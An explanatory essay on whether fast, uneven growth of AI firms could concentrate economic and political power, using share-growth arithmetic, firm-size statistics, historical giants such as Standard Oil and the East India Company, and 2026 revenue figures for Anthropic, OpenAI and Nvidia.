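# Unequal firm growth in an AI-driven economic expansion and the concentration of power

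## Firms, their share of the economy, and control over them

Artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow faster than it ever has, and most of that growth could happen inside the few firms that develop the most capable AI models, design and make the chips, or own the data centres. Neither outcome is certain, and faster growth would not necessarily be concentrated in a few firms. But if the economy became many times larger and a few firms took most of the increase, they would earn a large part of the world's income, and the people who run them might end up deciding what happens to everyone else.

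Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a podcast host that there is "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies" and that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the resulting concentration of power (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, states the worry more fully. 80,000 Hours fears a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. They might use AI to seize a government or an army, they might mislead the public so thoroughly that nobody organises against them, or they might become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain them. Unequal growth between firms matters mostly for the third route, though wealth would also help with the first two.

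The world is a long way from that today. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year) and that no company earns as much as 1%. The quarter is rounded, and a LessWrong essay also titled *Extreme power concentration* puts the United States at 26%. For companies, 80,000 Hours compared Walmart's revenue of $680 billion with a world GDP of $110 trillion, which gives about 0.6%. Amazon has since overtaken Walmart, with revenue of just over $700 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026). World output that year was $118.2 trillion in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so Amazon's revenue was also equal to about 0.6% of world output.

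Comparing a company's revenue with GDP is a common mistake that overstates the company's share of the economy. The mistake is harmless here, because even the overstated share is below 1%, but it matters a great deal in other cases.

### Revenue, value added, profit and market value

Halden, an invented AI developer, has revenue of $100 billion in a year from selling access to its models. To provide the service, it spends $60 billion on things it buys from other firms, mostly rented time on computers in their data centres. The remaining $40 billion is its value added, the part of the $100 billion that Halden itself produced. Out of this it pays $12 billion to staff and $1 billion in taxes on production, and it writes off $7 billion for the ageing of its own equipment. That leaves a profit of $20 billion before income tax. Investors expect the profit to grow, so Halden's market capitalisation,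 the total price of its shares, is $800 billion, forty times the yearly profit.

| Measure of Halden | Amount | Set against a world GDP of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation | $800 billion | 0.8% |
| Revenue | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Value added | $40 billion | 0.04% |
| Profit before income tax | $20 billion | 0.02% |

Only the value-added row is strictly a share of the economy. The value added of all industries sums to GDP, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Revenues sum to far more, because the same item is counted in the sales of several firms. *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) gives the example of a steelmaker that sells wire to a tyre company, which sells tyres to Ford, which sells cars. Adding up the three firms' sales counts the wire three times.

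De Grauwe and Camerman were responding to a popular claim that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations, which was based on comparing company sales with national GDP. They calculated value added for five large industrial firms by adding wages, depreciation and pre-tax profit, and found that it was about 25% of sales. For service companies it was about 35%. When they applied those ratios to the largest companies of 2000, 37 corporations remained in the top 100 and only two, Wal-Mart and Exxon, in the top 50. They admit that the method is crude. The economist John Quiggin, in *Factoid watch* (2003), accepted the correction in principle but was surprised that the ratio of value added to sales was so low.

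People still compare company revenue with GDP. Fortune says the combined revenue of the 500 largest companies on its 2026 list, $43.1 trillion, "represents more than one-third of the world's GDP". If their value added were 25 to 35% of sales, it would be about 9 to 13% of world output. The same ratios would put Amazon at about 0.15 to 0.2% of world output.

Those ratios would probably be too low for some AI firms. A shop mostly resells goods that other people made, whereas a chip designer with few rivals keeps much more of each dollar. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, took in nearly $216 billion in its most recent fiscal year and had $96.6 billion of cash left after running costs and investment, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Hits $5.5 Trillion* (2026). That cash was 45% of revenue, and value added also includes salaries, so Nvidia's value added was almost certainly higher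 still. The ratio also depends on how a firm organises itself. If Halden bought its own chips instead of renting computers, national accountants would treat the chips as investment rather than as an input used up during the year. Halden's value added would rise even though its customers got the same service.

Market capitalisation is much more misleading. The $5.5 trillion in that headline was the total price of Nvidia's shares in May 2026, about 25 times the company's yearly revenue. 24/7 Wall St. pointed out that this value exceeded the GDP of every country except the United States and China. But GDP measures activity over a period, while a share price reflects what investors hope a business will earn in future. This is why Barchart's *1 Company, 1.4 Billion People* calls a similar comparison between Nvidia and India both true and misleading.

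The apparent size of the whole industry also depends on the measure used. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, covers the 20 largest listed AI firms. In the United States, firms from that group made up between 30 and 40% of the stock market's value at the end of 2025, but only 11% of listed companies' revenue a year earlier (leaving out finance and property trusts). Investors were betting that these firms would later earn a much larger share of profits. They may be right, but market value reflects that expectation and so doesn't measure the firms' current output.

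### The layers of the AI industry

An AI product depends on a long line of suppliers. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing power, or compute. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the compute to train and run their models. Application companies build products on the models, such as tools that draft contracts.

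Money flows the other way. Part of what a law firm pays for the drafting tool goes to the developer, part of that to the cloud company, and part of that to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Adding up "AI revenue" across these firms therefore counts some dollars several times, as with the steel wire.

Frost and colleagues divide the industry slightly differently, combining chip equipment, manufacturing and design into one layer and adding a separate one for data. They also find that the layers correspond poorly to the boundaries between firms. The large listed American firms operated in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now operate in three to four. OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models but sell little compute or cloud service to others, so they still depend on suppliers, some of which also compete with them.

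### Who decides inside a company

A share normally gives its owner a claim on part of the profit and a vote. Shareholders elect the directors, and some major transactions need their consent as well as the board's, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. Their say is otherwise limited, and a law textbook on Open Casebook states that shareholders do not own and run the business.

A company's board of directors has the legal authority to manage it. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and section 141(a) of its *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. In practice, a board meets occasionally, approves the largest plans, and appoints or dismisses the chief executive, who makes everyday decisions about whom to hire, what to build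 and which customers to serve.

So the people who receive a firm's income can be different from the people who control it. An investor with 5% of Halden has a claim on 5% of its profit, or $1 billion a year before tax. Halden's chief executive might own no shares and would still direct how the company spends its money, what its models will refuse to do, and who gets access to the best of them. Who holds control can also differ between firms, because section 141(a) lets a company's founding certificate give the board's powers to someone else, and several technology companies use special share classes or trusts to give the votes to particular people or groups.

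### Concentrated development, provision and control

Control over an AI company is different from control over what its AI does. In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people who call AI "concentrated" conflate three things that can vary separately. Development is concentrated if a few organisations make most of the leading models. Provision is concentrated if a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Concentrated development need not lead to concentrated provision, since developers could license their models to many hosts. Control is concentrated if a few people determine what tasks the AI systems perform. It could range from a single president commanding every major system to billions of users each directing their own.

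When Barnett wrote, he saw clear signs that AI development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that the provision of AI was too. Control over AI seemed more diffuse to him because so many users chose what the systems did.

A commenter objected that the three form a chain of dependence, in which whoever holds the models and the servers can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected them to do so once AI began to advance very quickly. Barnett answered that Amazon could in principle override what its cloud customers do, but it leaves them a great deal of freedom because it needs their money and cannot use all those machines itself. He added that contracts and law could protect users further, as they protect a depositor whose bank technically hosts the account. He conceded that people may misjudge who is really in control, and that a government could always nationalise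 the companies.

The answer is convincing as long as renting out AI is the most profitable use of it. It is weaker if a developer can earn more by keeping its best systems for itself, for example to do research or to compete with its former customers. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already deploy some models internally without releasing them. The provider then allows control to be spread among users because this is profitable, and its board and chief executive could change their minds.

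### The steps from growth to power

For fast growth in a few AI firms to put a few people in charge of everyone else, five things have to happen.

1. The firms grow faster than the rest of the economy, and keep doing so for long enough that their share becomes large. A short boom would not be enough.
2. They hold on to the gains as profit. *Extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong essay, allows that competition may push the gains from AI developers to hardware makers or to the businesses that use AI. Large firms also lose their places: De Grauwe and Camerman found that only about half of the top industrial companies of 1980 were still in the top group twenty years later.
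3. A few people control the firms. Broad share ownership does not rule this out, and neither does a large customer base.
4. Those people turn economic power into political power. The LessWrong essay borrows a scheme from the sociologist Michael Mann, who separates ideological, economic, military and political power. Each can buy some of the others, but they are surprisingly independent: a powerful official at the FBI may find it hard to get rich or famous.
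5. Governments, courts, voters and rivals fail to stop them. Most people who hold power today would lose by this outcome, and 80,000 Hours expects them to resist if they can tell what is going on. It also warns that governments might lose their financial reason to serve the public if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes.

If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 3%. These odds are only illustrative, and the steps are not independent. A firm with lasting profits can spend them on politics, and political allies can protect its profits, so success at one step may make the others much more likely. Income could also become more concentrated even if the sequence broke. The LessWrong essay argues that if AI replaces workers, income moves from labour to the owners of capital whichever company wins, and ownership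 of capital is already far more concentrated than labour.

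## How a gap in growth rates changes a firm's share

A firm's share of the economy rises only if the firm grows faster than the rest of the economy. How soon that share becomes large depends on both growth rates.

### The share formula

Let s be the firm's share of GDP, counted in value added. The rest of the economy has a share of 1 − s, and the ratio s/(1 − s) gives the firm's size relative to the rest. For a firm with a tenth of the economy, the ratio is 1/9. If the firm grows at a rate f over a year while the rest grows at a rate g, the top of the ratio grows by a factor of 1 + f and the bottom by a factor of 1 + g. So:

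new ratio = old ratio × (1 + f)/(1 + g)

If both growth rates stay constant, the ratio is multiplied by the same factor every year. A firm with one thousandth of the economy has a ratio of 1/999, and a firm with half of it has a ratio of 1. For a firm to grow from a thousandth to a half, its ratio must rise 999-fold, which takes ln 999 ÷ ln[(1 + f)/(1 + g)] years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

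| Firm's yearly growth | Yearly growth of the rest | Years from 0.1% to 50% of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 3% | 6.5 |
| 200% (tripling) | 30% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 3% | 30 |
| 30% | 25% | 176 |
| 30% | 30% | never |

In the top row, the firm's share is small for the first four years. It is 0.3% after one year, 0.8% after two, 2.4% after three and 6.7% after four. Over the next three years it reaches 17%, 38% and 64%. The share then levels off because it cannot exceed 100%, although the firm is still tripling.

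A firm like this would also raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which is the average of the firm's rate and everyone else's, weighted by share. Once the firm had 17% of the economy, tripling again would raise world output by about 37% in a year, even if everyone else still grew at 3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous peak, so the growth of a single firm could alone meet this definition.

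Growth could also be fast everywhere. The same review gives about even odds, with little confidence, that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. Economists' forecasts differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of more than 30% growth a year with Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. If the rest of the economy did grow 30% a year, a tripling firm would still reach half of it, less than two years later than in the slow economy.

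For a firm with more ordinary growth, the growth rate of the rest of the economy matters much more. Growth of 30% a year is very good for a big company, and it was the median pace of the seven US firms that Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists as having gone from $10 billion to $100 billion of revenue in under a decade. A firm that kept up that pace in today's economy would need 30 years to go from a thousandth of the economy to half of it. If everyone else grew 25% a year, it would need 176 years. Fast expansion therefore concentrates an economy only if some firms grow much faster than the rest.

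Strictly, the change in a firm's share depends on the ratio of the two growth factors, and the difference in percentage points is only a rough guide to that ratio. Growth of 8% against 3% and growth of 30% against 25% are both five-point gaps, but the firm would reach half of the economy in 146 years in the first case and 176 years in the second.

A firm that grows more slowly than the economy loses share. If its output stays constant while the economy grows a hundredfold, its share falls to a hundredth of what it was, so a company with 1% of world output would end up with 0.01%. A hundredfold expansion takes about 156 years at 3% annual growth, but less than 18 at 30%. Many of today's largest companies could become an insignificant part of the economy this way, even if their output never fell. Even a firm growing 10% a year would lose half its share roughly every four years in an economy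 growing 30%.

### Growth in money and growth in output

The firm's growth rate and the world's are comparable only if both include inflation or both exclude it. Company revenue is reported in current dollars, which include inflation, but the usual 3% figure for world growth excludes it. In current dollars, the IMF projects world growth of about 7% for 2026. Using 7% instead of 3% in the formula only lengthens the tripling firm's time from 6.5 to 6.7 years. The change matters a great deal for a firm growing 10% a year, because its lead over world growth shrinks from 7 percentage points to 3.

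Falling prices can make a much larger difference. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the price of running a model at a given level of ability, adjusted for the longer answers that newer models give, fell by about 94% a year, so a dollar bought roughly sixteen times as much each year as the year before. Together, these estimates imply that the quantity of AI output from running models grew about 39-fold a year. The share formula should use only the 2.4-fold growth in spending. An industry's output can grow many times over while its share of the world's income rises little, if competition or technical progress cuts its prices almost as fast.

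Korinek and McKelvey use benchmark scores to measure quality, and they admit that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. The 39-fold figure may therefore be far off, but the gap between quantity and spending is so wide that the point would still hold.

### Epoch AI's six-year extrapolation

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known application of this arithmetic to AI. It starts from the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue multiplied up to a yearly figure), which had reached about $105 billion by August 2026, a little under a thousandth of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would grow about tenfold every two years and about a thousandfold in six, reaching roughly the size of today's world economy.

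You and Bye in effect call this calculation "very naive" and say it is not a reasonable forecast. They think it more natural to expect growth to slow as the developers approach the size of the largest existing companies. They also leave open how AI revenue would correspond to GDP. They conclude that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the entire economy by then.

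*The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "mysticism" to extend a trend without a causal explanation of why it should continue, and cites a joke graph in The Economist that predicted a 14-bladed razor. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats the six years as a prediction, but it applies less to You and Bye, who use the figure to show how much would have to happen if growth did not slow.

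Even if the extrapolation held, AI firms would only become as large as today's world economy. That would be about half of the new total, not all of it, provided everyone else still produced roughly what they do now. This is why the six years are so close to the 6.5 in the table.

Revenue must also be reduced to value added before it is compared with world output. Anthropic's figure in particular includes the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only the portion it receives. If value added were 40% of revenue, as it was for the invented developer Halden, the two companies would produce less than 0.04% of world output instead of 0.09%.

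This changes the starting point by a factor of 2.5 but delays the date by only about ten months, because the firm triples in size every year. With a ratio of 25%, the delay would be about sixteen months. The extrapolation does confuse revenue with GDP, but correcting that mistake doesn't change the answer much, and whether the tripling continues matters far more.

The correction has a larger effect on who receives the money. If the developers had revenue of $118 trillion and their value added were 40% of that, they would have value added of $47 trillion, and the other $71 trillion would go to chip makers, data centre owners, power companies and other suppliers. The developers' sales are a fairly good measure of the value added by the whole chain of firms behind an AI model, since the price of the final product includes every supplier's value added.

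Korinek and McKelvey point out that most AI output is an intermediate good, which other firms buy and use up in making something else. Suppose a law firm replaces $1 million of paralegal wages with $1 million of AI services and does the same work for the same fees. The law firm's value added falls by $1 million, and that of the AI developer and its suppliers rises by the same amount, so GDP does not change. AI firms can therefore gain share without making the economy grow, in which case the rest of the economy shrinks. The formula still holds, but f and g are no longer independent, because part of the AI firms' growth reduces everyone else's.

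### How chance alone spreads firms apart

Firms' sizes can diverge even when no firm has better prospects than the others. *Scaling behavior in economics*, by Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues, describes a model that the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. The model assumes that a company's growth rate does not depend on its size or on its growth the year before, and that companies do not affect one another. Economists call the assumption about size Gibrat's law. In the model, a firm of size S has size S(1 + ε) a year later, where ε is a random number.

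In a simple model, a thousand firms start with equal sales, and each year a separate coin toss for each firm decides whether its sales rise by 25% or fall by 20%. A rise and a fall cancel out exactly, so the typical firm ends up at its original size. After 20 years, about 21 firms will have had at least 15 good years, and each of these will be more than nine times its original size. Together, these 2% of firms will make about 14% of all sales. They grew through luck, not better products or managers, so a firm's large size alone is not evidence of a lasting advantage.

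Real firm sizes are even more unequal. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) used census data on about 5.5 million American firms in 1997. About 4,900 of them had between 1,094 and 3,280 employees. Each successive size class, covering firms three times larger, had roughly a third as many firms as the one before, with counts of about 1,660, 610, 178, 48 and 6. This is close to Zipf's law, under which the chance that a firm is larger than some size is inversely proportional to that size. Axtell found nearly the same pattern when he measured firms by revenue.

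*Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2023) uses confidential census records and finds that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fits firm sizes better than Zipf's law does. A mixture of a lognormal and a less extreme power law fits better still. Firm sizes remain unequal under all of these descriptions, but Zipf's law is unreliable for calculating the size of the very largest firm.

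Gibrat's model cannot be the full explanation either. In the model, the spread of firm sizes widens forever. Amaral and colleagues looked at every publicly traded US manufacturer from 1974 to 1993 and found that the distribution of their sizes hardly changed. They suggest that the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones, which Gibrat left out, partly explain this stability.

Over a longer period the distribution does seem to shift. In *Economic Growth and the Rise of Large Firms*, Chen (2026) cites estimates for the largest 1% of US firms which imply that about one in fifteen firms above a given size was at least ten times that size in 1995, and about one in ten in 2014. Chen also builds a model in which firms learn only from more productive firms. The largest firms in this model pull away from the rest even though the average growth rate is the same at every size, so concentration can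 rise while Gibrat's law holds.

### Large firms grow more steadily

Gibrat was roughly right about average growth. Amaral and colleagues found no significant relation between a manufacturer's size and its mean growth rate. But growth rates varied much less among large firms than among small ones. Hymer and Pashigian had already reported this in 1962, and in 1996 Michael Stanley and co-workers found that the standard deviation of yearly growth is proportional to size raised to the power −0.2. If one group of firms is a thousand times larger than another, the standard deviation of its growth rates is about a quarter as large.

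A spread a quarter as wide is a small reduction for a thousandfold difference in size. If a large company were a bundle of independent small ones, their ups and downs would mostly cancel, and the spread would be about one thirty-second as wide. Evidently, the parts of a company largely rise and fall together.

*Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* (Frey, Matin and colleagues, 2017) found almost the same relation for manufacturers from 1993 to 2015 and for most other sectors, but not for finance or utilities. In biotechnology, the relation was absent at first, when there were only 53 listed firms, and appeared as the industry grew. There may be too few AI developers today to infer much about them from regularities of this kind.

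The steadiness of large firms also has limits. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) reports that among listed US companies, sales rise or fall by a factor of more than 150 in about one yearly observation in a thousand, which would be practically impossible if growth rates followed a bell curve. Very large corporations are also somewhat more volatile than the −0.2 rule implies. Moran and colleagues tested and rejected the leading explanation, that a few big business units dominate a firm's results. They conclude that nobody yet satisfactorily understands the mechanisms of firm growth.

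Still, random growth at ordinary rates does not explain the largest firms well. In *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, the economist Erzo Luttmer calculated that if growth never depended on size, the median age of US firms with more than 10,000 employees would be about 750 years. *Explaining Growth* (Clement 2010) reports that the actual median in 2008 was about 75. Luttmer could match the real ages only by letting some new firms start with a much better product, grow very fast while that advantage lasted, and then slow down.

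That is a reasonable description of an AI developer so far, and it suggests that a growth gap can be real but temporary. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* reaches a similar view by a different argument. Better firms may systematically outgrow worse ones early in an industry's history, but growth should look random for most of the industry's life. The past record therefore gives no reason to dismiss a few years of extraordinary growth, but it does give some reason to doubt that such growth will last for decades.

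### Saturation and stacked S-curves

A firm's growth usually slows because its market fills up. In the simplest model, the firm's revenue follows an S-curve. It grows at a steady percentage rate while the market is nearly empty, and that rate falls as revenue approaches a ceiling. The mathematics is the same as for a firm's share of the economy, with the ceiling in place of the whole economy.

Take a firm with revenue of $100 billion that would triple every year if it had no ceiling.

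| Revenue after | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $10 trillion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $250 billion | $294 billion | $300 billion |
| 2 years | $500 billion | $833 billion | $900 billion |
| 3 years | $750 billion | $2.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 4 years | $900 billion | $4.5 trillion | $8.1 trillion |

A firm's early growth is a poor guide to how large it will become. After one year, a firm with a revenue ceiling of $10 trillion is almost indistinguishable from one with no ceiling. After four years, the first firm's revenue is less than 1% of world output, while the second's is nearly 7%.

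You and Bye describe a slowdown much like the one in the low-ceiling column, from tripling to doubling, then to 50% a year and eventually to the 20 or 30% of mature technology companies. They expect the easy technical improvements to run out and the number of new users to level off. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* adds limits from outside the market, such as shortages of power and water, a financial crash, or public disillusionment. It cites as a precedent Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which eventually ran into physical limits on how tiny circuits shed heat.

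But one S-curve can start before the last one has finished. You and Bye note that growth curves are often a series of stacked S-curves, and they see a possible example in AI. ChatGPT caused more than tenfold growth at OpenAI in 2023, growth slowed to threefold in 2024, and a second burst followed in 2026 after coding agents became much more capable. On this view, the total can keep growing quickly as long as new abilities keep opening new markets. The next such step might be automating large projects or office work outside programming, though nobody knows how many steps remain.

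The most useful distinction, according to You and Bye, is between progress and diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of an existing ability to more customers, and it slows after a few years whatever happens. Progress creates new abilities, each of which may then diffuse. They estimate that if revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and models then stopped improving, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry through diffusion alone. That would be very large for an industry, but under 1% of today's world output. To approach half of the economy, the industry would need progress to continue and customers to keep paying for it.

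### Signs that growth is bending

A firm's growth is slowing when its growth factor falls, meaning its revenue in one period divided by its revenue in the period before. This can happen even while the firm adds more dollars of revenue every year, so rising dollar amounts are no evidence against a slowdown. The firm's share, s, is also a poor guide on its own, because it levels off as it approaches 100% even if the gap in growth rates stays constant. The ratio s/(1 − s) is a better guide because, on a logarithmic scale, it follows a straight line while the gap is constant and bends downward only if the gap narrows.

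A single company's growth can slow only because a rival is taking its customers, so You and Bye combine the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. By their figures, the combined run-rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye note that growth may be starting to slow, but they warn against taking this literally, since the dates and amounts are uncertain, and the slower pace was still faster than in 2025.

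A burst of demand can also end abruptly. Epoch AI found only three US companies before the AI developers that had more than doubled their revenue in a year, starting from above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice. Gilead Sciences did it with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did it during a spike in gas prices. Revenue at both Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and then fell within two years.

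For AI, the most informative sign might be how revenue growth changes after the release of a much more capable model. If growth picked up again after each such release, that would support the idea of stacked curves. If better models only kept existing customers from leaving, the market as a whole would probably be approaching saturation.

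## How concentrated business has been, and how fast AI firms are growing

American business has slowly become more concentrated over about the past century. The leading AI developers have grown far faster than anything in that record, though they started from a tiny share of the economy.

### A century of slow concentration

The longest record comes from tax returns. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised the corporate statistics that the US tax authority, the IRS, has published every year since 1918. The IRS keeps individual returns confidential, so it groups corporations into size classes and publishes the number of firms in each class and their total assets, sales or income. Kwon and colleagues therefore estimated how much the very largest firms held by fitting a curve to each class. Other estimation methods gave almost the same results.

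In their longest data series, the largest 1% of US corporations held 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Sales and profits became more concentrated too. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards.

Over about 87 years, the top 0.1% of corporations went from 0.9 times the size of all other corporations combined to 7.3 times. That requires a growth gap of only 2.4% a year between the top group and the rest. Firms also entered and left the top group, so no single company had to sustain even that lead.

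The top 0.1% also contains several thousand companies, far more than a handful of dominant firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of the 20 or so biggest companies tend to find weaker trends. They also make no claim about market power, and profits as a percentage of sales show no long-run trend in their data. A big firm can even make a particular market less concentrated, for example by opening a shop in a town that had only one.

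Much of economists' recent interest in business concentration comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and co-authors. Using US census data that begin in 1982, they found that sales had become more concentrated in most industries, and that workers' share of income had fallen most where concentration had risen most. They suggest that customers now find it easier to switch to the best firm, so a small advantage in quality or cost wins a much larger share of the market. The "superstar" firms that gain this share spend a smaller part of their income on wages than other firms do, so as they grow, labour's share of the economy can fall even if no firm changes how it divides its income.

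Kwon and colleagues accept that concentration has risen since the 1980s, but argue that looking only at recent decades makes an old process seem new. The 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% in the 1970s, which online shopping and software cannot explain.

### Two earlier giants

Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. But oil was a small part of the economy, and Standard Oil's 1906 profit of a little over $80 million was roughly 0.3% of US output. New oil fields and competitors had already cut its share of refining to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies.

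The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, had much more power because it conquered territory and taxed the people who lived there. By the early 1800s, its army had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as Britain's own. Around 1810, it collected about £16 million a year in India, roughly 5% of Britain's national income, though most of this was tax rather than income from trade. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and army.

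In both cases a government ended the company's dominance, but it took a long time. The federal case against Standard Oil alone lasted four and a half years. A company that tripled in size every year would grow about 140-fold in that time.

The historical record is a poor guide to a very fast expansion, mainly because past growth was much slower. In the period that Kwon and colleagues studied, the US economy grew by a few percent a year, and no company came close to producing a tenth of national output. Rivals, courts and legislators had decades to respond to a firm that became too large. We can't tell from the record whether they would respond quickly enough to a firm that went from minor to dominant in six or seven years.

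### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's accounts became public in late October 2026, shortly before the company sold shares on the stock market. Readers can use them to check some of the run rates that journalists had reported earlier.

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Sales grew so fast that its run rate at the end of the year was about twice as high. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion according to the amended filing, slightly above the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The latest run rate, $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, combines 28 days of usage charges with one month of subscriptions and scales both up to a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion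 Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

| Date or period | Measure | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Revenue | nearly $4.6 billion |
| End of 2025 | Run rate | $9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Revenue | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Revenue | $11.6 billion |
| End of July 2026 | Run rate, as reported | $65 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Revenue | $17 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | Run rate | about $81 billion |

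If Anthropic's sales stayed at October's level through December, its 2026 revenue would be about $53 billion, more than eleven times its 2025 revenue.

Even so, growth has slowed. From the end of 2025 to the end of July, the run rate rose about sevenfold, or roughly a third each month. Over the next three months it rose by a quarter, or about 8% a month.

The slowdown seems to have been sharpest in August and September. July's run rate of $65 billion implies sales of about $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.6 billion of the third quarter's revenue for August and September, or $5.8 billion a month, only 7% above July. The calculation is rough because the July figure came from press reports and may not match the accounts exactly. Revenue rose to about $6.8 billion in October. This gives some support to Mowshowitz (2026), who expected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth would pick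 up again in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it isn't clear why. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls this the biggest open question about the company's finances. Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%.

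A shortage of computing power may also have held sales back. Anthropic bought some of its compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. (It would still have made a profit without $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.)

Anthropic has also signed contracts that make sense only if it keeps growing. EconoTimes reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is 87% of the October run rate. The company expects to incur roughly half of the total by the end of 2030. Williams concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup this spending.

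The figures for OpenAI are less reliable. You and Bye put its run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and at over $40 billion a year later. In early October 2026, the Financial Times cut its estimate from about $68 billion to $50 billion because of a miscalculation, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). The correction pushed down the share prices of chipmakers and cloud companies. The error was more than a third of the corrected figure, which is a good reason to prefer company accounts, where they exist, to leaked run rates.

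With the corrected figure, the two developers had a combined run rate of about $131 billion in October, up from $30 billion at the end of 2025. It grew more than fourfold in those ten months, about as much as it did in all of 2025. But since August, when it was about $105 billion, it has grown at a pace that would multiply it by roughly 2.4 in a year, which is slower than the yearly tripling in You and Bye's extrapolation.

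### Chipmakers and the stock market

Nvidia earns far more than either developer. In August 2026 it reported a quarterly profit of nearly $60 billion, according to *Nvidia almighty* (Mills, 2026). That is three and a half times Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter. Four such quarters would bring in about $240 billion of profit, or roughly three-quarters of a percent of US GDP. Standard Oil's profit in 1906 was less than half as large relative to the American economy, though both companies made many of their sales abroad.

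Nvidia told investors to expect revenue growth of roughly 70%. Some of the demand behind that growth depends on Nvidia's own money. Mills cites an estimate that the company is involved in more than $750 billion of AI investments, financing deals and partnerships, and some of its partners then spend heavily on its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the risk is low. But sales that a supplier helps finance are weaker evidence of lasting demand than sales to customers who pay from their own profits.

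Share prices have moved much more than sales. Nvidia's market capitalisation fell from over $5 trillion in late August to $3.6 trillion on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Apple was worth $5.1 trillion and Microsoft $3.8 trillion that day. Anthropic's shares started trading the same day. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and its value passed $2 trillion before noon and ended the day at roughly $1.75 trillion.

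Taiwan's TSMC and the South Korean memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung have also become very large relative to their home economies. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in a share offering in July, more than the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. Frost and colleagues calculated the largest AI firms' shares for Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other economies.

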